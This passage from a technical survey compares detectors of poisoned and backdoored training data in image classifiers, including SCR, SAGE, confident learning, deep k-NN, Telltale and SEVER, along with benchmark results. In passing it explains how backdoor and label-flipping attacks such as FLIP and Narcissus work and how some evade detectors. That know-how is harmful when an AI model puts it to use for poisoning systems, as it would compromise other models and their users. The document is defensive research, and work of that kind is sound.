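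The last step uses the direction of a residual because its length is a weak sign of poison when there are many features. Suppose clean residuals vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 400 directions, and a trigger adds a shift of 4 in one direction. A clean residual has a length of about 20.0, and a poisoned one about 20.4. The lengths have a standard deviation of 0.7, so the two groups overlap heavily. Along the direction of the shift, however, their means are four standard deviations apart.

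*SCR* illustrates the procedure with a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 that poisoned 10% of one class. Clean and poisoned samples overlapped in the original features but were much easier to separate in the residuals. Only the attacked class exceeded the screening threshold.

### How SCR compares with other detectors

Yang and colleagues tested SCR on twelve attacks, eight dirty-label and four clean-label. They ran all twelve on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 (50,000 images in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (100,000 images in 200 classes). Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

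Four of the eight other detectors (SCAn, Beatrix, SPECTRE and FLARE) were described earlier. SAM-Beatrix applies Beatrix to a model trained to be less sensitive to small changes in its parameters. PSBD measures shifts in the model's predictions, AGPD uses activation gradients, and Confusion Training also trains on deliberately mislabelled clean samples. The table shows average recall, followed by the average false positive rate.

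| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% |
| Beatrix | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |
| PSBD | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% |
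| AGPD | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% |
| FLARE | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% |
| SCAn | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% |

SCR's recall was at least 98% in every test, while each of the other detectors fell below 80% against at least one attack on each dataset. On the three original, unpoisoned datasets, SCR flagged no classes and removed nothing.

A detector's results in one laboratory may not carry over to another. Some of the older detectors did much worse here than in their designers' own tests. When its designers poisoned 10% of the data, FLARE found more than 95% of the poison in nearly all attacks. Here it found only 7% in a simple sticker attack that poisoned 1% of the data. SCAn failed to identify the attacked class under targeted contamination on any of the three datasets, although Tang and colleagues had reported near-perfect results against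 that attack on CIFAR-10 with the same amount of poison. Differences in the network or the clean set may explain the conflict.

SCR's false positive rates are percentages of all clean samples in the dataset, but SCR removes samples only from classes that fail its screen, so the losses are concentrated in those classes. On CIFAR-100, a rate of 0.43% is about 210 clean images, or roughly two-fifths of the attacked class's 500 images if SCR flags only that class. Under targeted contamination the rate was 0.98%, which would be almost the entire class.

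Even so, models retrained on the filtered data had an overall accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of that of models trained on clean data, and the average attack success rate was below 1%. Accuracy on the attacked class was 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 86.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.3% and 89.9% when Yang and colleagues removed all the poisoned images and nothing else.

### Which parts of SCR matter

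Yang and colleagues replaced parts of the method one at a time. When they scored samples by the length of the residual instead of its direction, recall on CIFAR-100 fell from 99.9% to 16.0%. It fell to 25.5% on Tiny ImageNet and 70.2% on CIFAR-10.

Without the class screen, recall hardly changed, but false positive rates rose to 47–63% because of a form of overfitting. SCR fits the shift to the samples it is inspecting, so even in a clean class it finds some direction in which they happen to vary. The inspected samples then score higher along that direction than the reference samples, which are used to set the threshold but not to choose the direction.

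The method of rebuilding samples also affected recall. Subtracting the nearest reference gave a recall of 18.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on the other datasets, probably because any one image differs from the sample in too many ways. Subtracting the average of all the references gave 90.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Using the average of the five nearest references gave 80.1% on CIFAR-10 and 65.6% on Tiny ImageNet.

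*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole models. It uses a few clean samples to suppress a class's own features while searching for signs of a backdoor, so any remaining signal is more likely to come from a trigger.

### Limits of SCR

SCR is designed for backdoors with a single target class, and its screen depends on that class standing out. In an all-to-all attack every class contains poison, so there may be no clean majority to compare against. Ma and colleagues had the same problem with Beatrix, whose usual test for attacked classes doesn't work against such attacks.

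SCR also needs many verified samples when there are many classes. Recall levelled off at around 30 verified samples per class, and smaller sets covered too little of the normal variation. Thirty per class is 300 images for CIFAR-10 (0.6% of the data), 3,000 for CIFAR-100 (6%) and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet (6%).

A third limit arises when developers train only the last few layers of a ready-made network, as those with little computing power often do. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that clean and poisoned samples then blend together in the late layers. In a sticker attack that poisoned 20% of the target class, SPECTRE detected only 22% of the poisoned samples, and Confusion Training detected none, even with 1,000 clean samples. SCR may have the same problem, since its features also come from a late layer.

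### Why verified samples are hard to get

A defender can sometimes collect reference samples from a trustworthy source, but this is not always practical. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives the example of crowdsourced video, where guaranteeing clean data would mean monitoring how people record and upload it.

An alternative is to have people inspect a sample of the training data. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *META-SIFT* with 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and gave each set to three inspectors. The inspectors saw each image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

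In a study by Zeng and colleagues, inspectors missed about 8% of images with flipped labels, 11% of those with both a wrong label and altered content, and more than 86% of those with only altered content. They also flagged 9% of clean images. For the content-only attacks, discarding every flagged image would lower the poisoned share only from 10% to about 9.5%. The images were just 32 pixels wide, and the researchers leave the effect of higher resolution to future work.

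Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual frequencies in images and relies on 100 reference images. It caught 99.95% of poisoned samples when all the references were clean, but only 3.11% when one was poisoned. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random draw of 100 images has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image.

Four other defences also became less effective when some of their references were poisoned. After one of them, which removes backdoors from trained models, was applied, attacks succeeded 13% of the time with 1,000 clean references but 82% of the time when eight of those were poisoned. Beatrix and SCAn tolerated far more contamination in their designers' tests, so the danger from poisoned references depends heavily on how a method uses them.

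### Selecting clean samples automatically

A defender who needs only a small clean set doesn't have to find all the poison. They can run an outlier detector and keep the samples with the lowest scores. Zeng and colleagues tried this with five scores and found that many of the selections were worse than random. In one clean-label attack that poisoned 10% of the target class, all 100 images that one method chose from that class were poisoned.

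Meta-Sift relies on the assumption that a model trained on clean data will make large errors on poisoned data. It searches for the split of the dataset that gives a model trained on one part the highest loss on the other. Trying every split would be impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. It repeats this process with several models and randomly altered copies of the images, averages the weights, and keeps the samples with the highest averages in each class.

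In all twelve attack settings, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with no poisoned images among them. With references chosen this way, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of the poisoned samples in a sticker attack, compared with 89.3% using a genuinely clean set. However, Zeng and colleagues consider Meta-Sift reliable only for selecting up to about 5% of a dataset, which is more than enough for SCR on CIFAR-10 but slightly less than it needs on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet.

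Zhang and colleagues instead select samples that stay in the largest cluster of their class at every layer and keep the same near neighbours from layer to layer. They then use these samples to find more clean data. The full system built on this selection outperformed all 14 existing defences they tested. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses an outside model, CLIP, which is trained to match images with text, to pick out a clean subset for defences that need one.

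*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses no clean references. Its method trains a model to learn the backdoor and forget the normal task, which makes the poisoned samples easier to separate. The paper calls working without references the most practical setting but also exceptionally difficult.

### Using known poison as a reference

An investigation that confirms some samples as clean may also confirm others as poisoned. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds. On CIFAR-10, its method needs only 22 verified samples: two clean samples from each of the ten classes and two poisoned samples.

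SAGE takes its representations from a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, so the poison cannot influence them. It scores a suspect sample x by comparing it with each verified sample j:

ĝ(x) = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, j))

Here gⱼ is 1 if sample j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The similarity sim ranges from −1 to 1, and τ controls how much extra weight the most similar references get. The score is therefore the weighted share of references that are poisoned, and SAGE removes any sample that scores at least 0.5.

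A sample equally similar to all 22 references scores 2/22, or 0.09. At τ = 13, roughly the value learned in some of the experiments, SAGE removes a sample only if its similarity to the poisoned references exceeds its similarity to the clean ones by about 0.18.

Han and colleagues first tested SAGE against three clean-label attacks on single inputs, including the one by Shafahi and colleagues. Each attack planted 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. SAGE found 480 to 500 of them on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total, 35–51% of them clean. The attack success rate fell from as high as 100% to 5% or less.

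The other defences found less of the poison or removed far more data. Deep k-NN, which compares a sample's label with those of its neighbours, found at most 219 poisoned images on average. EPIC, which removes samples with isolated gradients, discarded about 20,000 images when the model was trained from scratch but found fewer than 100 of the 500 poisoned images. Han and colleagues also used Meta-Sift in reverse, removing the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, and found at most 105. Meta-Sift was designed to find clean samples, so this test puts it at a disadvantage.

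SAGE was weaker against four clean-label backdoors, cutting attack success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%. FLARE reduced them to 10% or less, but it removed so much data that the model's accuracy fell to 46–55%. SAGE kept accuracy above 92%.

On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images in the one attack tested. The attack success rate fell from 30% (six of 20 trials) to 10% (two of 20), which is weak evidence of an improvement.

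The choice of verified clean samples also affects how many clean images SAGE removes. It removed 180–220 when Han and colleagues took the same number of samples from each class, and 1,500–2,200 when they drew them at random. If a class has no clean references, the known poison may be the closest match for its genuine images. Han and colleagues did not test what happens when a verified clean sample is actually poisoned.

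The figure of 22 samples also excludes the images a defender must check to find the two poisoned ones. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a perfect inspector who checks them at random would need to examine about 200 on average to find two. The inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' study missed most poison of this kind. SAGE is therefore best suited to a defender who has already traced an attack to a few samples and wants to find the rest.

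## Checking whether labels fit their samples

The detectors described so far mostly use labels to sort samples into groups, then look for anomalies within each group. A defender can also check the labels themselves by comparing each one with the labels of similar samples or with a model's prediction. If a photograph labelled "cat" resembles hundreds labelled "dog", either the label is wrong or the photograph is unusual.

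### Label sanitisation

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, corrected suspicious labels by a vote among neighbours:

1. For each training sample, find the k samples with the most similar features.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbours and the share of them that carry it.
3. If that share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the sample the neighbours' label. Otherwise leave it alone.

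For example, with k = 10 and η = 0.8, an email labelled "spam" becomes "legitimate" only if at least eight of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "legitimate". The defender can repeat the procedure until no more labels change.

The method works well against attackers who want to do as much damage as possible, because they tend to flip the labels of samples far from the boundary between two classes, where the neighbours still carry the original label. Near the boundary the classes overlap, so the vote can also change genuine labels.

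In tests on breast cancer records, handwritten digits and spam, each with 100 training samples, the attacker repeatedly flipped whichever label raised the classifier's error most. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the average error by 2.8 on the cancer records, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam data. Sanitisation brought the error back to about its pre-attack level on the cancer and spam data, and to slightly above that level on the digits. When there was no attack, sanitisation made the classifier slightly worse.

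Paudice and colleagues set η to 0.5 and chose k using 100 trusted samples. A larger k worked better when many labels were wrong, and a smaller k when few or none were. Raising η left more genuine labels unchanged, but also more flipped ones.

### Deep k-NN and attacks on single inputs

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar vote to late-layer representations. The method deletes a sample if its label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours.

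They used it against clean-label attacks that target single inputs, including the one by Shafahi and colleagues. A person would agree with every label, but a clean model places the planted dog photograph among the fish photographs, so most of its neighbours are labelled "fish" and the majority vote is "fish", not "dog".

Deep k-NN, tested on 16 sets of 50 such images, removed 799 of the 800 and 0.6% of the clean images. Removing the images farthest from the centre of their class caught only 395 of the 800. A second attack surrounds the target's representation with several planted images. Deep k-NN removed all 510 images planted this way and 4.3% of the clean ones. Neither attack succeeded after deep k-NN filtering.

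These results depend on computing the representations with a model trained on clean data. A developer who trains a whole network on the suspect data does not have such a model. Deep k-NN also did much worse in the tests of SAGE.

### Choosing k and protecting small classes

Planted samples can vote for one another. If 50 planted "dogs" are close together among the fish and k is 60, each planted dog has 49 planted neighbours and only 11 fish, so it stays in the training set. With k = 120, the fish outnumber the planted neighbours 71 to 49, and the sample is removed. Peri and colleagues therefore want k to be more than twice the number of planted samples. Since the defender doesn't know that number, they recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. Larger values bring in too many votes from other classes, and the trained model's accuracy fell sharply once k exceeded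 four times the class size.

This advice works poorly for small classes. Suppose a class has 30 samples, the others have 50, and k is 100. A genuine sample from the small class has at most 29 neighbours with its own label. If 50 of its other neighbours carry the label of one nearby class, that label wins the vote and the defender deletes the genuine sample. If a planted sample with the nearby class's label has the same neighbours, its label matches the vote and the defender keeps it.

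In tests by Peri and colleagues, deep k-NN became less reliable when the target's class had less than about 70% as many samples as the others. Copying that class's samples until all classes were the same size restored nearly perfect protection. However, they tested only planted samples that carried a large class's label. If the planted samples carry the small class's label, copying multiplies their votes too.

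### Confident learning

A model's predictions can take the place of neighbours' votes. The simplest check flags every sample whose label differs from the model's prediction, but a model tends to repeat the labels it trained on, and it may be more confident about some classes than others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, dealt with both problems as follows:

1. Split the training set into four parts. Train a model on three and use it to predict class probabilities for the fourth. Repeat until every sample has an out-of-sample prediction, meaning one from a model that did not train on it.
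2. For each class, average the probability that the models give to that class across all samples carrying its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each sample, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. The most probable of these is the suspected true label. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the sample out of the count.
4. Enter the counts in a table with a row for each given label and a column for each suspected true label. Flag the samples for which the two differ.
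5. Remove the suspected errors and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for cat and 0.7 for dog. If a sample labelled "cat" has a dog probability of 0.75, it goes in the "cat" row and the "dog" column, so the defender flags it. If its dog probability is 0.65, its cat probability is at most 0.35. Both are below their thresholds, so the sample doesn't enter the table. The simplest check would have flagged both samples. Because the cat threshold is higher, a sample labelled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.75 isn't flagged.

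Confident learning also uses the table to estimate how many labels are wrong. If 100 samples are labeled "cat" and the table counts 81 of them as cats and 9 as dogs, the method scales these counts up to total 100 and estimates that 10 are dogs. One version then removes the 10 samples whose dog probability exceeds their cat probability by the most.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the table identifies every wrong label and no others. The chance of a labeling error must depend only on the sample's true class, and each label must be more likely on samples of its own class than on samples of any other. The predicted probabilities can be imperfect, as long as no prediction error moves one across its threshold.

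Confident learning works well on unplanned errors. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested it on eleven sets of image labels with human or artificial errors. On average, 85% of the samples it flagged had wrong labels, and its AUROC was 0.97. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

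### How common honest errors are

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to look for accidental labeling errors in ten well-known datasets. They showed each flagged sample to five paid workers, except in the two largest datasets, where they showed only a random selection of the flagged samples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

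| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |

The average across all ten datasets was 3.3%, and the highest was about 10%, for a collection of quick drawings. These are minimum figures, because the workers saw only flagged samples. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators relabel the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the photographs show objects from several classes,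 so a correct label may be only one of several possible answers.

Accidental labeling errors can easily outnumber poisoned samples. In a training set of a million images where 12% of the labels are wrong by accident, a perfect label check would flag 120,000 accidental errors. If an attacker had flipped another 1,000 labels, the poisoned samples would make up less than 1% of the flagged images.

In practice, checks also flag correct labels. Northcutt and colleagues had workers check flagged labels, and on average only 51% were wrong. The false alarms included a photograph cropped to show only part of a sewing machine, and a photograph labelled as an aeroplane but taken from inside the cockpit.

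### Random, class-dependent and chosen errors

Researchers often test label checks on random errors, in which every label has the same chance of changing to any other. Class-dependent errors are more realistic, because people are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. Human errors also depend on the individual image, since people are more likely to mislabel a blurred tiger than a clear one. According to *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), this last kind of error is the most suitable for modelling real annotation mistakes.

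Confusing images are also the hardest to check. Li and colleagues found that 35% of the wrong human labels on CIFAR-100 were from the same broad group as the true class. Their gradient-based detector caught 28% of these errors and 54% of the rest.

An attacker can choose which labels to flip. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the whole training set and can change any labels, as long as it is fewer than half of them. It treats random flips and human mistakes as the special case of an attacker without a strategy.

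Such an attacker can break the assumptions behind both kinds of check. Confident learning's proof requires the chance of a labelling error to depend only on the true class, and this doesn't hold if the attacker picks particular images to mislabel. The neighbour vote relies on most labels around a sample being right, but an attacker can flip a whole cluster of similar samples so that their neighbours share the same wrong label. The attacker can also pick images that already look like the new class.

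An attacker may find few images whose new label would match their neighbours' labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, counted the CIFAR-10 images that an attacker could relabel while at least half of the neighbours already carried the new label. Of the 5,000 dog images, 265 could be relabelled "cat", and none of the 5,000 truck images could be relabelled "deer".

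### Testing label checks on a label-only backdoor

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can also create a backdoor, without putting the trigger in any training image. The FLIP attack in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) first trains models on an ordinary backdoored dataset and records how their parameters change. It then searches for labels on the clean images that would make a new model's parameters change in the same way, and flips the labels where this search most strongly favours a wrong class. Flipping 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.8 percentage points.

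Dey and Islam tested label checks against the FLIP attack with 1,500 flipped labels, or 3% of the dataset. They ran the same neighbour check on representations from different models. When the attacker wanted dogs with the trigger to be classified as cats, the check had an AUROC of 0.546 on representations from a model trained on the poisoned labels. The AUROC was 0.967 with representations from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, and 0.995 with representations from a model of the same design as the poisoned one but trained on the correct labels. Training on the poisoned labels had therefore spoiled the first model's representations.

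Accidental label errors can also degrade the representations. Li and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 39% of the labels wrong. After two passes through the data, a vote among ten neighbours flagged 45% of the samples. After 40 passes, the model had fitted the wrong labels, and the vote flagged only 9%. Han and colleagues consider deep k-NN ineffective when the attacker manipulates labels, but the DINOv2 result suggests that this depends on where the representations come from.

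Dey and Islam also compared three checks that used DINOv2: a neighbour vote, confident learning and a class-average check. The class-average check dropped the fifth of each class farthest from its centre, then tested whether a sample was closer to another class's average than to its own. Each check removed the same number of images, between 5% and 6% of the dataset, and the researchers then trained a new model on the rest.

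| Check | AUROC, dog to cat | Attack success, dog to cat | Attack success, truck to deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 94.7% | 99.7% |
| Neighbour vote | 0.967 | 53.6% | 8.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| Class average | 0.951 | 25.7% | 0.2% |

For dogs and cats, the class-average check had the lowest AUROC but gave the best protection. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but a defender removes only the top few per cent, where this check put more of the flipped labels. Even a model trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats, so no check could be expected to reduce the attack success rate to zero.

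On trucks and deer, SPECTRE, which used the poisoned model's representations, did almost as well as the class-average check, with an attack success rate of 1.0%. But it removed 10,000 images, while the class-average check removed 2,981. On dogs and cats, SPECTRE also removed 10,000 images, and the attack still succeeded 51.3% of the time.

The class-average check also let about a quarter of attacks succeed on two other pairs of classes. Truck to deer was the only pair tested in which an attacker had no plausible images to relabel, so its near-perfect result may not be typical. DINOv2 already separates the CIFAR-10 classes very well, and Dey and Islam did not test it on images unlike those it was trained on, such as medical scans, where its representations might be less useful.

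### Backdoors with a trigger in the image

Dirty-label backdoors, such as the stop signs with stickers labelled "speed limit", can be detected by looking for wrong labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists confident learning among the tools that can select such samples for human review. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* instead uses CLIP, an image-and-text model. It scores each sample by the negative logarithm of the probability that CLIP gives to the sample's label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

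Out-of-sample predictions alone may not expose these backdoors. If the poisoned signs are spread evenly over the four parts of the training set, each model trains on three-quarters of them and can learn that the sticker means "speed limit". It then predicts "speed limit" for the poisoned signs in the remaining part, which matches their false labels. Splitting the data prevents a model from memorising an individual error, but not from learning a pattern that many errors share. The defender needs a model trained on other data, or one trained without labels.

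The poisoned samples in a clean-label backdoor attack are all correctly labeled, so even a perfect label check would pass every one. If the attacker also distorts the images, as Turner and colleagues did, a model's confidence in the correct label could fall enough for a check to flag some of them, but the check would be detecting the distortion rather than the trigger.

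## Tracking per-sample gradients and behaviour during training

The poisoned samples in a clean-label backdoor can pass every label check, but they still have to change the model. A defender who controls training can watch for this change. Some detectors track the model's loss on each sample during training, and others examine per-sample gradients.

### What determines the size of a gradient

The gradient has its simplest form in a classifier's last layer. Let h be a sample's representation just before that layer, and let W be the layer's weights, with one row per class. The layer computes a score for each class, z = Wh, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

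pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the sample's label is class c, the usual loss is −log p_c, which equals −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its derivative with respect to zₖ is pₖ − 1 for the labelled class and pₖ for every other class. Let y be a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The derivatives then form the vector p − y, the prediction error. Since zₖ is the product of row k of W with h, the chain rule gives

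∂ℓ/∂W = (p − y)hᵀ

The size of this matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is ‖p − y‖ × ‖h‖, the prediction error times the length of the representation.

Suppose two samples have representations of equal length. One is mislabelled, and the model gives its label a probability of 0.02 and the true class 0.98. Its error vector has entries of −0.98 and 0.98, and therefore a length of about 1.39. The other is a backdoor sample that the model has fully learned. The model gives its label 0.99 and one other class 0.01, so its error vector has a length of about 0.014. The mislabelled sample's gradient is 98 times as large.

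Whether a poisoned sample's gradient is large or small depends on when in training the defender measures it. An untrained model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has an error of 0.95 on every sample, clean or poisoned. A stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" then behaves like any other mislabelled sample until the model learns to associate the sticker with that label. After that, its gradient is among the smallest in the dataset.

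### Samples that the model learns too quickly

For many backdoors, the loss on poisoned samples drops very early in training. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and plotted the average loss. It fell faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones in every case. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data).

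A trigger predicts the label every time, so it is easier to learn than the many features that distinguish a cat from a dog. Accidental labelling errors share no such pattern, so the model has to memorise them individually, and their loss tends to stay high until late in training.

Flagging the samples with the lowest loss can catch many clean samples, because their loss also soon becomes low. In a sticker attack on CIFAR-10, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs were poisoned. Li and colleagues reversed the direction of training for any sample whose loss fell below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 61% for its label. This kept the loss on clean samples from settling near zero, but the loss on poisoned samples fell too fast for the reversal to hold it back. With this change, the 500 images with the lowest loss were all poisoned ones. The procedure needs no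 clean data and took about four minutes, compared with 40 for an ordinary training run.

However, the training set contained 5,000 poisoned images, so recall was only 10%. When Li and colleagues deleted the 500 images and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded every time. They instead used the 500 images to make the model unlearn the backdoor, by training it to raise its loss on them. Across ten attacks, this cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 8%.

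Some backdoors are harder to learn than others. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, used the low-loss method as a detector, flagging a larger number of samples. Its recall was 90% on a sticker attack, 19% on an attack that warps images slightly, and 0.2% on one that gives each image its own trigger. The researchers attribute the failures to the extra epochs a model needs to learn such triggers.

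Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, found cases where this pattern reversed. In a targeted contamination attack, whose trigger works on only one class, poisoned samples often had higher loss than clean ones. With Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor that uses a computed trigger and needs only 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, poisoned samples had higher loss throughout training.

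### Confusion Training

A defender can also stop the model from learning the clean data. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, proposed Confusion Training, which alternates between batches of suspect data and batches of verified clean samples with random labels. The randomly labelled batches have a much larger weight in the loss.

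The random labels break the link between ordinary features and classes, so the model can no longer reliably label a picture of a dog as "dog". None of the randomly labelled samples contains the trigger, so the model still links the trigger to its target class. The defender flags the samples whose given labels the model still predicts. In the gradient formula, the prediction error stays large for clean samples and shrinks for poisoned ones.

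Confusion Training requires an extra model and a clean set, which for CIFAR-10 is 250 to 2,000 images according to Qi and colleagues. They tested it against 14 attacks on images and malware, and it outperformed 14 earlier defences. But it found only 12% of the poison when Gao and colleagues tried it on the Narcissus attack, whose trigger resembles real features of the target class. The random labels may have broken the trigger's link to the class along with that of the real features.

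### Loss trajectories

Low loss in the first epochs is a property of some backdoors only. Gao and colleagues looked for a more general difference in the loss trajectory, the sequence of a sample's losses from one epoch to the next. Their detector, Telltale, works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data in the usual way and record every sample's loss after each epoch.
2. Find the point where the loss on held-out data levels off, and discard the epochs before it. In a 120-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with a sticker attack, this left epochs 93 to 120.
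3. Compress each remaining sequence into a shorter one with an LSTM, a type of neural network designed for sequences.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves. Keep the strength (amplitude) and the position (phase) of each wave.
5. Cluster the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated points out. It doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance, so a clean dataset can come out as a single cluster.

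The late epochs matter because the losses of poisoned and clean samples fluctuate differently then, even though both are low. Using full loss trajectories, Telltale detected 90% of the poisoned samples in the sticker attack and wrongly flagged 2.1% of clean ones. Using only the late epochs raised detection to 99.9% and reduced false positives to 0.17%.

Removing the Fourier step also made detection much worse, with recall falling to 83% and the false positive rate rising to 40%. A Fourier transform alone preserves the relative distances between sequences, so the improvement must come from the split into amplitude and phase or from a change of scale, which affects the result because DBSCAN uses a fixed radius. Gao and colleagues argue instead that sequences are easier to separate by frequency.

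Telltale needs only one ordinary training run and no clean reference set. Gao and colleagues compared it with Confusion Training and with ASSET, which uses a clean set to train a model to have low loss on clean samples and high loss on poisoned ones. The table shows recall, then the false positive rate.

| CIFAR-10 data | Telltale | Confusion Training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 96% / 0.6% | 12% / 8.3% | 91% / 1.5% |
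| Targeted contamination | 98% / 0.5% | 97% / 2.4% | 73% / 37.5% |
| Attack that blends representations | 95% / 2.0% | 93% / 4.9% | 65% / 24.6% |
| No poison | – / 1.2% | – / 6.6% | – / 37.0% |

Against Narcissus, Telltale flagged 24 of the 25 poisoned images but also about 300 clean ones, a false positive rate of 0.6%, so only about 7% of the flagged images were poisoned. It flagged around 620 images in the unpoisoned dataset, so a defender can't treat a few hundred flagged images as proof of an attack.

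Gao and colleagues examined Telltale's errors on the warping attack. Telltale missed 67 poisoned images, but the backdoored model did not assign 40 of these to the attacker's target class, so it had not properly learned the trigger from them. Telltale also flagged 104 clean images. The model misclassified 61 of these, which were probably natural outliers.

The method also works on tasks without classes, since every training task has a loss. In a test on estimating age from photographs, the attacker added a white square to 1% of the faces and labelled them as age 50. Telltale found all the poisoned faces and flagged 0.04% of the clean ones. It also found at least 94% of the poison in two audio and two text datasets. The attack in the third row of the table was designed to defeat detectors that use representations, but Gao and colleagues did not test an attack designed to imitate clean loss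 trajectories.

### SEVER and the direction of gradients

Unlike a loss, which is a single number, a gradient has a direction. Poisoned samples can shift a model's parameters only if their gradients add up rather than cancel out. When training has converged, the average gradient over the dataset is close to zero, so the clean samples' gradients must balance those of the poisoned samples. If 1% of the samples are poisoned and their average gradient is 99 units long, the clean samples have an average gradient of 1 unit in the opposite direction.

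Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, built a filter on this imbalance. SEVER repeats these steps:

1. Train a model on the current dataset.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each sample's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
3. Score the samples as the spectral signatures method does, but with a matrix of gradients instead of representations: τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)², where v is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
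4. Remove the samples with the highest scores and return to the first step.

SEVER comes with a guarantee about the final model. Suppose an attacker inspects the clean data and replaces any share ε of it. Suppose also that the gradients of the remaining clean samples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and that their average is within σ√ε of the average over all genuine data. Both conditions must hold at every setting of the parameters. Then, with a probability of at least 90%, SEVER returns parameters at which the average loss on genuine data has a slope of at most

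γ + O(σ√ε)

Here γ is the slope at which ordinary training stops, and O omits a constant factor. Quadrupling the amount of poison doubles the second term. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, whereas the error of most simpler filters grows with that number. If the loss function is convex, and so has no misleading local minima, a small slope also means that the loss is close to its lowest possible value.

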